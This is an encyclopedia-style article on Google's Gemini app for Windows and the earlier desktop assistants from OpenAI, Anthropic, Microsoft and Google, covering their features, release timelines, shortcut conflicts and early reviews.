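# Google's Gemini desktop app for Windows

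## How AI assistants came to the Windows desktop, 2024 to early 2026

On 10 September 2026, Google released a Gemini app for Windows 10 and 11. Pressing Alt + Space opens it on top of whatever program is in use. Pettigrew (2026), the Google product director who announced the app, wrote in *The Gemini app is now available for Windows* that it can pull information from the user's Gmail and Google Drive, make images and video, and take on longer jobs through an agent then called Gemini Spark.

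Google uses the name Gemini for a family of AI models and for the assistant it builds on them. People type or speak a request, and the assistant answers in text, pictures or other media. The assistant had 950 million monthly users by the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that cited the results of Google's parent company. But it had no desktop program until 2026. By September of that year, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude had been on Windows for almost two years, and Microsoft had built its own assistant, Copilot, into Windows.

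### What an installed app adds

To use an assistant in a browser tab on a Word report, someone has to find the tab, paste in the text and copy the answer back. A desktop app is a program that the user installs and opens outside the browser, in its own window. For Gemini for Windows, Google's *Download Gemini for desktop* lists a taskbar icon, another in the system tray beside the clock, and a system-wide shortcut, meaning a key combination that opens the program whichever window is active. The shortcut usually opens an overlay, a small window on top of the work in progress. Long before any assistant used Alt + Space, those keys opened the menu with the minimise, maximise and close commands on Windows.

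Google still does the heavy computing for the Gemini app in its own data centers, as Android Authority (2026) noted on launch day. The models behind the leading assistants need far more memory and processing power than an ordinary computer has, so the app sends the request, with any file or screenshot, over the internet and shows the response. Small models do fit on a PC. Chrome stores a 4 GB file for one of them, Gemini Nano, on eligible computers, according to PPC Land, but Nano is much smaller than the models used in the Gemini app.

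An assistant installed as a program can reach more of the computer than one running in a browser. Browsers isolate web pages from the rest of the machine, so a page gets only what the user types, uploads or chooses to share. If the user and the operating system allow it, an installed program can capture the screen or open a folder. It can also move the pointer and press keys, which the companies call computer use. Gemini can read Gmail and Google Drive from either a browser tab or an app, because both are stored on Google's servers.

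This reach matters more when the assistant works as an agent, an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out a task in several steps. An agent with access to a folder of receipts can read them and fill in an expense sheet, whereas a chatbot only explains how to set one up.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released its ChatGPT desktop app on the Mac first, initially to paying Plus subscribers and then, on 25 June 2024, to everyone, with Option + Space as the shortcut. According to OpenAI's *Windows App* release notes, Plus, Team, Enterprise and Edu subscribers could test an early Windows version from 17 October, in which Alt + Space opened a small "companion window" for chatting beside other work.

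The label "early" was fair, because the ChatGPT app still lacked some features. For $20 a month, users could hold text conversations, create images, upload files and use the o1 "reasoning" models, which OpenAI was then previewing. Campus Technology's *'Early Version' of ChatGPT Windows App Now Available to Paid Users* (2024) noted that voice was missing, and Windows Central (2024) reported that the app also lacked the GPT Store, OpenAI's catalogue of customised chatbots.

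OpenAI filled several of the gaps within a month. It added voice conversation on 30 October. On 7 November it let users take a photo with the webcam and change the shortcut keys, and on 14 November it added a button that takes a screenshot with Windows' own Snipping Tool and adds it to the chat. Windows Central reported that free users also had the app by 15 November.

With all of these features, users chose which pictures or files to give ChatGPT on Windows. But on the day Windows got its screenshot button, OpenAI gave Plus and Team subscribers on the Mac a beta in which ChatGPT read text directly from coding programs such as Apple's Xcode. Windows repeatedly trailed the Mac over the next two years, at OpenAI and other companies.

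The larger change came on 9 July 2026, two months before Google's launch, when OpenAI released a new desktop app for Windows and Mac. It combined ordinary chat with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for jobs such as analysing a budget or preparing a slide deck. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the app could use the files and programs on the computer and had a built-in browser for web-based work. Its Computer Use feature could click, type and move files across the user's programs in the background, once or on a schedule. Plugins linked ChatGPT to outside services, including Gmail, Google Drive, Outlook and Slack. A Windows user could therefore have an assistant from OpenAI that read Google mail and operated the PC, while Google still had no Gemini app for Windows.

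OpenAI at first limited Work to paying customers on the web and on phones, but the desktop app included it on every plan, even Free. Longer tasks used up more of a plan's allowance. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the agent needs the user's permission to use local files and desktop programs, and OpenAI said that users would decide when the agent had to stop for approval. As evidence that the agent worked, OpenAI offered accounts from a customer and from its own staff, including one that its finance teams had cut the monthly closing of the books from days to hours. It gave no error rates with these accounts, so they are a poor guide to how often the agent would fail at other users' tasks.

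People who already had the older app could keep it under the name ChatGPT Classic. OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* says Classic will get further model updates and security patches, but that new agent features may appear only in the new app. From 16 July, Work conversations that ran in the cloud synced between computer, web and phone, while local ones stayed on the PC. OpenAI added voice to Work and Codex on 23 July. In August it gave the Mac app an optional record of the user's activity in programs and websites, which ChatGPT could consult later. This feature did not come to Windows before Google's launch. OpenAI also released a public preview of the desktop app for Linux that month, but it could not control other desktop programs.

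### Claude

Anthropic released its Claude app for Windows and Mac on 31 October 2024, the date on the company's announcement as reproduced by TestingCatalog (2024). The app was a public beta for both free and paying users, so it reached Windows users without a subscription about two weeks before ChatGPT's Windows app did. According to Windows Central, its shortcut was Ctrl + Alt + Space, which did not conflict with ChatGPT's.

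The app offered little beyond the shortcut. McKay, in *Claude Desktop App Now Available for Mac and Windows*, found no major differences between the app and the website. McKay also warned readers not to confuse the app with computer use, which Anthropic had introduced for developers the same month. Computer use let developers write software that directed Claude to look at a screen, move a cursor and type, but installing the app did not provide these abilities. TestingCatalog did find traces of a screenshot tool behind a feature flag, a switch developers use to hide unfinished functions.

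Claude Desktop left beta a year later. Fla (2025) reported in *Claude Desktop is now generally available with new screenshot feature for Mac* that the app had new, Mac-only ways to capture a screenshot, share a window or start speaking with a press of Caps Lock. Anthropic requires Mac users to grant two system permissions to use the overlay for these features, one for recording the screen and one for accessibility functions. On 18 December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Desktop gained a link to Anthropic's Chrome extension, which let users start a task in the app and have Claude carry it out on websites.

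Cowork, which Anthropic introduced on 12 January 2026, turned the app into an agent for ordinary office work. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The user picks a folder on the computer and describes a task.
2. Claude makes a plan and works through it, with reports along the way.
3. It reads, edits or creates files in that folder as the task requires. It might sort and rename a heap of downloads, or turn a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses.
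4. The user can add further tasks or comments without waiting for the first job to finish.

Claude can read and edit only the folders and services that the user has opened to it. At launch, Cowork ran on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The model itself ran on servers, as with every assistant here. Claude works on the real files in the chosen folder, so the virtual machine does not protect them. Anthropic warned that Claude could delete local files if it was instructed to or misread an instruction. It also warned of prompt injection, text hidden in a web page or document that an AI system mistakes for an instruction from its user.

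The first version was only for the Mac and for subscribers to Anthropic's expensive Max plan. Pro subscribers got it on 16 January, and Team and Enterprise customers got it a week later. The Windows version came out for all paid plans on 10 February, 29 days after the first Mac release, with all the Mac version's features. In 2024, Windows users had waited nearly four months after the general release of ChatGPT for the Mac, and the version they got had fewer features.

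Anthropic released computer use to ordinary subscribers on 23 March 2026, as a research preview for Claude's Pro and Max plans. According to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), Claude first tried a connector, a direct link to a service such as Slack or Google Calendar. If no connector existed, it controlled the browser, mouse, keyboard and screen. It needed the user's permission before it entered a new application, some applications were off limits by default, and the user could stop it at any point. Anthropic's automatic checks also scanned activity inside the model for signs of prompt injection. The company warned that complex tasks sometimes needed a second try and that working through the screen was slower than using a connector. It advised users to keep sensitive data away from the feature. The computer also had to stay awake.

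Windows support again came slightly later than Mac support, though accounts differ on the day. Anthropic's post lists both systems as supported. The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) dates Windows access to 3 April, while Thurrott's *Anthropic Brings Claude Computer Use to Windows* puts it one week after the Mac. An Anthropic representative told Thurrott that Claude could now open a user's apps, navigate the browser, work on local files and do "anything you'd do sitting at your desk". That overstates what Claude could do, given the restrictions Anthropic itself lists.

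Cowork left preview on both systems on 9 April. On 7 July Anthropic began extending it to the web and phones, starting with Max subscribers, and tasks could then run on Anthropic's servers. These tasks continued after the user closed the laptop, and scheduled tasks ran without any device online. Users no longer needed the desktop app for work on cloud documents and mail, but they still needed it for anything that existed only on the PC.

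### Copilot

Microsoft could include its assistant in Windows without persuading users to install it. It began adding Copilot to Windows 11 as a preview in September 2023, a year before either rival had a Windows app, and in January 2024 it announced a Copilot key for new PC keyboards. The key serves the same purpose as the keyboard shortcuts other companies have to use, and it also advertises the assistant to people who have never looked for one.

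By January 2025, Microsoft was promoting Alt + Space as the default shortcut for its Copilot app on Windows 11, according to a Windows Latest report cited by PPC Land. ChatGPT had used the same shortcut since October. Being placed in Windows was not enough on its own to win Copilot a large web audience. It drew about 2% of visits to generative AI websites in the year to May 2026, though that figure excludes use inside Windows and Office.

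### Gemini on Windows before the app

Google did not control the operating system on these machines, but it had a website and the Chrome browser. The simplest way to use Gemini on a PC was to open the site in any browser, and the site gained significant features in the winter before the desktop apps. According to Google's *Release Notes*, Gemini Agent became available there on 18 November 2025 to adult subscribers in the United States on Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive plan. It split a task into smaller steps, used Gmail, Calendar and live web browsing to complete them, and asked for confirmation before sending an email or making a purchase. Personal Intelligence followed on 20 January 2026 as a beta that let American subscribers to the Pro and Ultra plans connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search to the assistant. The connection was off by default.

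Users could install the Gemini website through Chrome or Microsoft Edge as a progressive web app, which has its own icon and opens in its own window. Pureinfotech's *How to install Google Gemini as an app on Windows 11, 10*, a guide last updated in January 2026, gives the steps. In Edge, the user signs in to the Gemini site, opens the three-dot menu, and finds the install command under "More tools" and then "Apps". In Chrome, the command is under "Cast, save, and share". Gemini then appears in the Start menu, and the user can pin it to the taskbar and resize or uninstall it like other software.

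The home-made version had the same chats, extensions and subscription features as the website. Google's eventual app differed from it less than the word "app" might suggest. 9to5Google's *Google brings Gemini for desktop app to Windows* (2026) describes the September program's window as basically the website with a side panel. The Google app's clearest advantage was a shortcut that worked from any other program.

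Gemini in Chrome instead put the assistant inside the browser, next to the open page. PPC Land reported that Google introduced it to Mac and Windows users in the United States on 18 September 2025, in English only. An update on 28 January 2026 added a side panel, which let users continue a conversation without leaving the current tab. The panel was more closely integrated with Google's other services and could edit images.

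The same January update began a preview of auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks in the browser. The preview was open to Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States on Windows, macOS and Chromebook Plus laptops. Google excluded business and education accounts from the entire update. PPC Land reports that auto browse, which it says can book travel and fill in forms, arrived on the same three systems on 14 July 2026. Google's notes date the preview to January, so the July date probably marks a wider release.

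Auto browse, which worked within the browser, was the closest Gemini came to acting on a Windows PC before September 2026. It could fill in an airline's booking form, but the user still had to upload or paste in a Word draft or a folder of scans from the hard disk.

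## April to August 2026: Google's search app for Windows and Gemini for Mac

Google released a search app for Windows on April 14, 2026, and a Gemini app for Mac the next day. The Windows app opened with Alt + Space and gave AI-written answers, so some news sites mistook it for a Windows version of Gemini, which did not exist until September.

Tech Edition's *Google launches Gemini app for Windows desktops worldwide* mislabels Google's Windows search app as a Gemini app in its headline. Engadget's *Google unleashes a native Gemini app for the Mac* makes the same mistake in passing, referring to "a Gemini Windows app" released the day before. Kamil's (2026) *Google Puts Gemini On macOS, Windows Devices With New Native Apps* distinguishes the two apps and notes that Google called the Windows program the "Google app for desktop". An April 2026 article about a Gemini app for Windows is almost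 certainly about the search app.

### The search app for Windows

Google had been testing the program since September 2025 in Search Labs, where people can try unfinished search features. According to BGR's *Google Has A New Windows App That Lets You Search The Web*, testers had to switch on the experiment before they could download the app, and they could change the shortcut and the app's access to Drive and local files. The April release could be downloaded without joining the experiment. Google called this version "upgraded" but did not explain what was new, according to Neowin's *Google upgrades its desktop app for Windows*.

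Alt + Space opens a search box on top of the program in use. It searches the web, files on the computer, installed programs and files in Google Drive (Mahagaokar, *The Google app for desktop is now available for Windows users*, 2026). The results open in a floating window. 9to5Google's *‘Google app for desktop’ launches on Windows* (2026) compared the local search to Spotlight, the Mac's built-in search box.

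The app includes AI Mode, a form of Google Search that writes an answer with links and takes follow-up questions. With Google Lens, users can select part of the screen, such as a line of foreign text or a homework problem, and search for it or translate it. They can also share one window or the whole screen and ask a series of questions about it.

The app came out worldwide but only in English. Google's product page also lists Windows 10 or later and a minimum age of 13 as requirements. Google did not offer AI Mode to every account or in every country, so some people could install the app but not use its main AI feature. The AI answers need an internet connection (Brinkmann, 2026).

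PCWorld's *Hands on* (2026) describes the app's local search as a disappointment to its reviewer, who had hoped to replace Windows' own search and File Explorer. Windows search found far more of the PC's contents for the word "Google" than Google's app did. The app could not find files in OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, and did not seem to search Google Photos. The review is unclear about files on the hard disk, first describing them as visible to the app and then saying that local documents were not. This may be because Windows often keeps the Documents folder inside OneDrive.

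Screen sharing did better, though PCWorld tested it with only one game on one PC. With Microsoft Solitaire open, the app identified cards and talked the reviewer through the moves, but it misread some cards and made others up. PCWorld rated it well above Copilot Vision, Microsoft's equivalent, but that comparison is not valid because, according to a correction added later, PCWorld had tested the wrong version of Copilot.

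### Telling it apart from Gemini for Windows

Google's product page still offered the search app in June 2026, and Google does not appear to have announced since then that it is withdrawing the app. A Windows user may therefore have both programs.

Google does little to explain the difference. Mahagaokar, who works on Search, announced the first program without once using the word "Gemini", while Google's download page for the Gemini desktop apps leaves out the search app. The name does not settle much either, since AI Mode runs on Gemini models. PCWorld found that its answers looked just like Gemini's and called the app a front door to the assistant. The functions are easier to separate:

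| | Google search app for Windows | Gemini for Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 14 April 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| Main purpose | Finding things on the web, the PC and Drive | Chatting with the Gemini assistant and giving it tasks |
| Source of AI answers | AI Mode in Google Search | The Gemini app |
| Languages | English | Every language the Gemini app supports |
| Default shortcut | Alt + Space | Alt + Space |

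The shortcut in the last row is a nuisance for anyone who installs both apps. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini gains a Windows desktop app opened with Alt Space* noted that Google's launch post for Gemini for Windows did not explain what happens when another program already uses the shortcut. Users can avoid the conflict by choosing a different key combination in Gemini's settings.

### Gemini for Mac

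News of the Mac app leaked about a month before its release. MacRumors' *Google Working on Native Gemini AI App for Mac to Rival ChatGPT* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Google had given testers an early version with only "critical features". The finished app was free and available wherever Google offered Gemini. Google had previously made Gemini apps only for Android and iOS.

The app needs macOS 15 or later and an Apple processor, so it does not run on Macs with Intel chips. People could sign in with a personal, work or school account. According to Google's *Now available* (2026), the app was on by default for every organisation that had already enabled Gemini, and the same administrator controls applied.

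Option + Space opens a small bar called the mini chat, and adding the Shift key opens the full window. 9to5Google's *Google launches native Gemini app for Mac* (2026) found that users could attach files from the Mac, Drive or Google Photos, make images, video and music, or start a longer research report from the bar. By default, the mini chat keeps a conversation for ten minutes after the user leaves it. iDrop News' *Google’s Gemini App Hits the Mac* describes a setting that extends this to 30 minutes or clears the chat immediately. The full window also shows earlier conversations from the website.

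Josh Woodward, who leads the Gemini app, called the Mac version "100% native Swift" in a post quoted in 94040's *Gemini For Mac Doesn't Seem Like A Big Deal*. Swift is Apple's programming language, and a native app builds its windows from the operating system's own components instead of displaying a web page inside a frame, as many desktop apps do. Woodward also wrote that a small team had built more than 100 features in under 100 days, which would put the start of the work in January 2026 at the earliest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, partly credited Antigravity, the company's AI coding tool. The team used it to go from an idea to a working prototype in a few days, according to Techlomedia's *Google Brings Gemini to Mac* (2026).

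Early reviewers liked the Mac app's convenience more than its abilities. MacStories' *Google Releases Gemini for Mac* found it better than a home-made web app, with the same tools as the website. Android Authority's *I tried the new Gemini Mac app* (2026) complained that it could not find local files and programs, as the Windows search app could. Unlike Spotlight, its small bar could not show the result of a multiplication in place. The app also lacked Gemini Live (Google's mode for spoken conversation) and support for a second Google account. In April, Google offered Windows users the search app but no Gemini app.

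### How sharing a window changes the answer

The mini chat had one important item that the website's menu lacked, "Share window". Google's example is a user who is looking at a complicated chart and asks Gemini for the three biggest takeaways "here". The answer depends on how much of the screen the user has let Gemini see:

1. If the user shares nothing, Gemini receives only the typed question. It can explain how to read a chart in general, but it has no way of knowing which chart "here" refers to.
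2. The user clicks "Add files and tools", then "Share window", and chooses the window with the chart. Gemini now has the visible contents of that window to work from, including the labels and figures, and can answer the question. It does not get anything further down the page.
3. The user can also open the Mac's privacy settings and turn on Accessibility for Gemini. Apple provides this permission for programs such as screen readers, which have to read and operate other software. With it, Gemini can read a whole web page, including the parts that are off the screen.

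The third step can change an answer completely. For example, a user might have a contract open in the browser, with a clause on early termination in view and an exception to it several screens below. An assistant that gets only the visible part could report the clause correctly and still give the wrong advice.

By the summer, users could share more quickly by pressing both Command keys together to add the frontmost window to the chat, according to Google's *Gemini for macOS*. The Accessibility permission by then also let Gemini use all the files in a local folder the user had shared, in addition to full web pages.

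Apple decides what other companies' programs may read from a Mac's screen. AppleInsider's *Google Gemini Mac app focuses on speed over deep integration* warned that if Apple tightened those rules, Gemini could face limits that Apple's own assistant would not.

### Voice on the Mac, 29 July

In its April form, the Mac app could look at a user's work but could not put anything into it. The user read the answer in Gemini's window and copied it back by hand. Google previewed a way round this at its developer conference in May and released it on 29 July, free to all users of the Mac app but only in English. (Subscribers to the Ultra plan had meanwhile received the Spark agent on the Mac, on 30 June.)

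The user holds down the Fn key in any program, speaks, and lets go. A small bar with a sound wave appears at the bottom of the screen, according to HotHardware's *Google Now Lets Mac Users Talk To Gemini In Virtually Any App*, and Gemini types the text at the cursor. By default, it transcribes the speech but removes the "ums", applies corrections made mid-sentence, and adds paragraphs or bullet points. For longer passages, the user can double-tap Fn to start recording and tap again to stop. MacRumors' *Gemini for Mac Adds System-Wide Voice Dictation and Screen-Aware Commands* (2026) pointed out that a double press of Fn is also one of the ways to start the Mac's own dictation, so some people may already use that shortcut.

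A second mode, which Google calls reasoning, lets Gemini treat speech as an instruction about what is on the screen. It is off by default, and the user can turn it on in the settings. *Gemini for macOS adds new natural language capabilities* (Friedman and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a dog owner who highlights vet's files and asks for a summary of the dog's medical history in an email to the kennel. Gemini reads the files and writes the summary into the program in use. The user can also highlight rough notes and ask for an executive summary, or select an illustration and ask for a dark version of it.

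Highlighting serves the same purpose as sharing a window, but it is more precise because it identifies the paragraph or file the user means when saying "this". Gemini will also overwrite the highlighted text, so Google advises users who want to keep it to deselect it after they start speaking.

With reasoning on, Gemini has to distinguish dictation from instructions, which can sound identical. A manager dictating an email might say "turn these notes into a summary" as a request to a colleague. Google says Gemini tells the two apart "intelligently" but gives no error rate in its announcement. People who mostly dictate have a good reason to leave reasoning off.

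### Why the Mac came first

Google has not said why it released Gemini on the Mac before Windows. In its release notes, Google gives a "Why" for every new feature, but its reason for the Mac app, less switching between programs, applies equally to PCs. Woodward introduced the app with the words "We heard your feedback", so some users had presumably asked for it, but that does not explain the order. In a launch post that Engadget quoted, Michael Friedman, a product manager for the Gemini app, promised only more news about a "desktop assistant" in the coming months.

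Google's rivals had also often released Mac versions first, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT and Anthropic did with Cowork. The choice of Swift may have lengthened the wait for Windows users, because Apple's interface components do not run on Windows and Google would have had to rebuild the interface. This could explain a delay, but not why Google started with the Mac. Gemini for Windows followed 148 days after the Mac version, without window sharing or the Fn-key voice features.

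## September 2026: what Google released for Windows

The app that Google released on 10 September put nearly everything on the Gemini website into a Windows program.

### Requirements, price and accounts

Gemini for Windows requires Windows 10 or later, though Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini App for Windows* presents it as a Windows 11 app. Many Windows 10 users cannot upgrade because their PCs do not meet Windows 11's hardware requirements. Google's download page lists support for x64 processors, the Intel and AMD chips in most PCs, and ARM64 processors, the Qualcomm chips in many thin laptops. Pettigrew mentioned neither type in the launch post, as PPC Land pointed out the same day.

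Google offers the app in every country and language that Gemini supports, but some features have more limited availability. Google's Help Center article *Use the Gemini app for Windows* covers installation and everyday use.

The download and ordinary chat are free. In a footnote to the launch post, Pettigrew wrote that the Spark agent and the video model Gemini Omni require a Google AI subscription and a user aged 18 or over, and that availability varies. The footnote does not name the plan. According to PPC Land, Google AI Pro cost $19.99 a month at the time and Google AI Ultra $99.99. Free users did not see advertisements, and Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, said in January 2026 that the company had no plans to put any in the Gemini app.

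Users who sign in with the same Google account on a PC, a phone and the website see the same chat history on all of them. Gemini's memory, the details it keeps about a user from earlier conversations, also carries over. Someone can start planning a trip on a phone and continue on a PC without explaining it again. *Use Gemini Apps*, a general guide from Google, says people can sometimes use Gemini without an account, depending on their location and device, but Google saves their activity only after they sign in.

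### The main window

According to Thurrott, the sidebar holds past chats, the user's documents and media, recent creations, tools for making images and video, and notebooks, which group the material for a project. It also has the Daily brief, one of Gemini's personalisation features. Subscribers can open Spark from the same window. All this will be familiar to anyone who uses the website, and Pettigrew presented it as a place to reach "everything you use Gemini for already".

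Pettigrew suggested asking Gemini to draft a project summary from Gmail and Google Drive, as an example of how the app connects with Google's other services. The download page also lists Docs and Calendar, and its suggested uses include finding details in long email threads and comparing notes from several meetings. If a supplier sent a quote by Gmail in March, a user filling in a budget in Excel could press the shortcut and ask Gemini to find it, without opening the mailbox.

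Payne (2026), in *Google launches a dedicated Gemini app for Windows*, praised the app's connection to Google services as an end to copying and pasting by hand. That is true for material in the connected services, but not for Outlook messages or Word files on the hard disk, which may be most of what an office user has on a Windows PC. Droid Life's *There's a Gemini App for Windows Now* (2026) says the app connects to all of a user's Google services, but Google's download page names only four.

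The app makes images with Nano Banana, a model that Google added to Gemini in August 2025. People had made more than 5 billion images with it by mid-October 2025, according to PPC Land. Google's example for the Windows app is a custom illustration for a presentation. Pettigrew's footnote does not apply to Nano Banana, so free users can make images too.

Gemini Omni makes the videos. Google announced it in May 2026 as a model that combines Gemini's reasoning with media generation. Its availability already varied between Google's products before the Windows launch. Google limited Omni editing in Google Vids, its video editor for office work, to paying subscribers, and it excluded the European Union and the United Kingdom when it showed an Omni feature for YouTube Shorts. 9to5Google called the video model Gemini Nano in its launch report, but Nano is the small model that Chrome stores on some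 computers.

Android Authority's *Gemini's new Windows app lets you talk to Google's AI* (2026) found no apparent difference between making images or video in the app and in a browser window.

### Alt + Space

In Windows, Alt + Space traditionally opens a window menu whose commands include moving and resizing the window with the arrow keys. People who work without a mouse depend on this menu. It is also the usual way to recover a window that has ended up off-screen, for instance after someone unplugs a second monitor. Pressing Alt + Space and then M lets the user move the window back with the arrow keys.

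When a program uses Alt + Space as a system-wide shortcut, the key combination loses its usual Windows function for as long as the program holds it. TechRadar's *Fed up with Copilot in Windows 11* raised this complaint when Microsoft pushed the shortcut for Copilot. Windows Latest's *Copilot Alt-Space on Windows 11* (2025) reports that, after an update, a pop-up urged users to adopt the shortcut, which had already worked for Copilot.

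By September 2026, ChatGPT, Google's own search app and PowerToys Run all used Alt + Space by default. PowerToys Run finds and starts programs, and is part of PowerToys, Microsoft's free set of extra Windows tools. Two of Microsoft's own programs already conflicted over the shortcut before Google released Gemini for Windows. Windows Central's *Gemini is finally on Windows 11, but there’s a shortcut clash* warned the day after the launch that new Gemini users might have to reassign some keys.

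Only one program can normally hold the Alt + Space shortcut. While testing Copilot, Microsoft said in a statement quoted by TechRadar that Windows gives the shortcut to whichever app started first and is running in the background. TechRadar found the wording unclear but read it in much the same way. The rule concerns how Windows handles shortcuts, so it should also apply to Gemini.

On a PC with both ChatGPT and Gemini, it would work like this:

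1. The user turns on the computer, and both programs start automatically. ChatGPT happens to load first and gets Alt + Space.
2. The user presses the keys and ChatGPT opens. Gemini is still running, and the user can open it from its icon on the taskbar or in the system tray.
3. If the user closes ChatGPT completely and then restarts Gemini, Gemini should get the shortcut. Closing only ChatGPT's window may not be enough, because a program can keep running in the tray.
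4. After the next restart, the result depends again on which program loads first.

The last step would be frustrating, since the same keys could open a different assistant from one day to the next. Giving each program its own combination is simpler. Google says users can change Gemini's shortcut in the app's settings at any time. Thurrott found preset combinations in the app and an option to create a new one. PPC Land had reported on launch day that Google had not said in its post whether users could change the shortcut, so readers of the early coverage could easily have thought it was fixed.

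The user can also leave Gemini on Alt + Space and change the other apps' shortcuts. In the original ChatGPT app for Windows, the setting is called "Companion window hotkey", and the new shortcut must begin with Shift, Ctrl, Alt or the Windows key, according to Nerds Chalk's *How to Change Hotkey for Launching ChatGPT on Windows*. PowerToys has highlighted conflicting shortcuts in its settings since version 0.94, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11 hotkey conflicts are a pain*.

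Changing Gemini's shortcut brings back the old Alt + Space window menu only if no other program uses the same shortcut. If Copilot or PowerToys Run is also installed, Alt + Space may open one of those instead, and the user has to change those shortcuts as well.

### Checking a fact in an open document

Pettigrew's first example of using the shortcut is a quick fact-check on a document. Suppose someone writing a report in Word has typed that the Suez Canal opened in 1896 and suspects the year is wrong.

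1. The user presses Alt + Space. The overlay opens on top of Word, with the report still visible around it.
2. The user types "Is this date right?" Gemini receives the question and nothing from Word. It may know something about the user from earlier chats, but it cannot tell which date the question is about.
3. The user goes back to the report, copies the sentence and pastes it into the overlay. The app sends the sentence and the question to Google's servers, and Gemini can now answer that the canal opened in 1869.
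4. The user returns to Word and corrects the year by hand.

The download page listed screen sharing only for the Mac at the time, so Windows users had to supply the document's text themselves. People are likely to miss this second step because the overlay sits directly over the document and Google's example doesn't indicate that they have to copy anything.

For a longer passage, uploading the whole file is easier than pasting. A screenshot works for something the user cannot copy, such as a figure inside a picture. If the report is stored in Google Drive, the user can ask Gemini to find it there, but Gemini would then read the Drive copy, which may lack the user's unsaved changes.

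On a Mac, the user could have shared the Word window instead of copying the sentence in step 3. They could also have highlighted the sentence and asked Gemini aloud to correct it, which would have saved the retyping in step 4. This would save only a few seconds for a single year, but an editor checking forty dates in a long report would notice the difference.

Engadget's *A native Gemini app is finally available for Windows PCs* advises readers to verify Gemini's fact-checks, because generative AI makes mistakes. The opening of the Suez Canal is easy to confirm in any encyclopedia. For an obscure figure from a company's accounts, the user would do better to ask Gemini for its source and open it.

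### Windows and Mac on launch day

Google's Gemini apps for Windows and Mac shared a name and most of their functions. The Mac version had come out five months earlier, and Google had since added features to it that involve other programs on the computer.

| | Gemini for Windows | Gemini for Mac |
|---|---|---|
| System | Windows 10 or later, x64 or ARM64 | macOS 15 or later, Apple processors |
| Default shortcut | Alt + Space | Option + Space; with Shift for the full window |
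| Gmail, Drive, Docs and Calendar | Yes | Yes |
| Images and video | Yes | Yes |
| Screen sharing | Not listed | Yes, with both Command keys |
| Dictation into other programs | Not listed | Yes, in English |
| Voice commands that edit selected text | Not listed | Yes, if the user turns them on |
| Local files for the agent | Reported by Android Authority, not listed by Google | Yes |

Google promised to bring more native features to Windows "over time" but gave no dates. The ChatGPT and Claude apps could already capture the screen on Windows, so Google could technically have offered at least screen sharing at launch. Google did not explain the delay in its launch material.

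Some of the launch coverage describes the Mac app incorrectly. Windows Central says that pressing both Command keys starts dictation on the Mac, but that shares the screen, and dictation uses the Fn key. Payne dates the Mac app to July, but Google was already adding voice to it by then. Lilly (2026), in *Google Gemini Just Leveled-Up With A New App For Windows*, says the Mac app was released several years earlier, although it was five months old.

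### Whether the app is native

Engadget and Payne both called the Windows app native. Google had introduced the Mac version in April as "a native desktop experience", but in the Windows announcement Pettigrew used "native" only for capabilities still to come.

The Windows app installs as a program and has a taskbar icon, but the first reports suggest that it may be a web page shown in its own window rather than a native app like the Mac version. Windows Central found that it worked much like Gemini on the web, and 9to5Google remarked that the window is basically the website.

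Opening Windows' Task Manager while Gemini is running is a better test of whether the app is native than judging by its appearance, since a company can make a native program look exactly like its website. Programs built on web technology usually start several browser-engine processes, which Task Manager lists under the program's name. None of the launch reports describes such a check, so "installed" or "desktop" is a safer word for the app than "native".

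A news site's description of Google's program as "native" is weak evidence that it is, because even Microsoft has used the label loosely on its own operating system. In December 2024, Microsoft promoted a "native" Copilot app for Windows 11, but Windows Latest found that it was a web app and used a great deal of memory.

What the app can do matters more to most people than how it is built. Web-based programs can have system-wide shortcuts, and they can capture the screen if their makers add the necessary code. Their makers can also improve the website and the app together, which would suit a company that wants the same Gemini everywhere. Web-based programs usually use more memory than native ones, because each may run its own copy of the browser engine.

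### Whether the app is lightweight

Pettigrew described the app as "lightweight and quiet" and promised it would not slow down the PC. Engadget, 9to5Google and Thurrott attributed this description to Google. Payne wrote that Google also promised the app would not hog memory, but the launch post does not mention memory.

Google gave no figures to support the claim. PPC Land found no installation size or minimum memory requirement in the announcement. In *Gemini trafiło na Windowsa, ale nie instalujcie. Brakuje kluczowych funkcji*, a hands-on for the Polish site Instalki, Malinowski (2026) complained that the app wasted disk space but did not say how much. The early reviews contain no measurements of memory or processor use either, so the claim remains untested.

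It is plausible for the processor, because the PC only has to display Gemini's answers. It is less certain for memory, because the app has to keep running in the background to respond to its shortcut, so it occupies some memory all day, even when nobody uses it.

A useful test would measure memory use on the same PC before Gemini starts, with the app idle in the tray, with a long conversation open in the app, and with that conversation open in a browser tab instead. The tab might well use less memory for people who keep Chrome or Edge open, because they already have a browser engine running. The difference would hardly matter on a new computer with plenty of memory, but it could on an old Windows 10 laptop with 4 GB.

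### What the first reviewers thought

The reviewers who liked the app valued its shortcut, which lets users reach Gemini without opening a browser. TechRadar's *Google just gave every Windows 10 and 11 PC a Gemini key* describes Alt + Space as remarkably convenient and the quickest way to use Gemini on a PC, with room for improvement. Lilly called the release far from groundbreaking but a bit more convenient than a browser tab. Neither reviewer credited the app with improving Gemini's answers.

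Sean Endicott, a reporter at Windows Central, already preferred Gemini to Copilot after a month of using Gemini as an editor, because it was often more accurate at correcting text. He wrote that Copilot "felt like a modern Clippy", referring to the animated paper clip that used to interrupt people in Microsoft Office. In the site's poll on proofreading with AI, however, 29% used Copilot, 21% used Microsoft Editor and 11% used Gemini. The results suggest that many people in Google's target audience already used a Microsoft product, but the voters were readers of a site about Windows who chose to take part, so the figures do not describe PC users in general.

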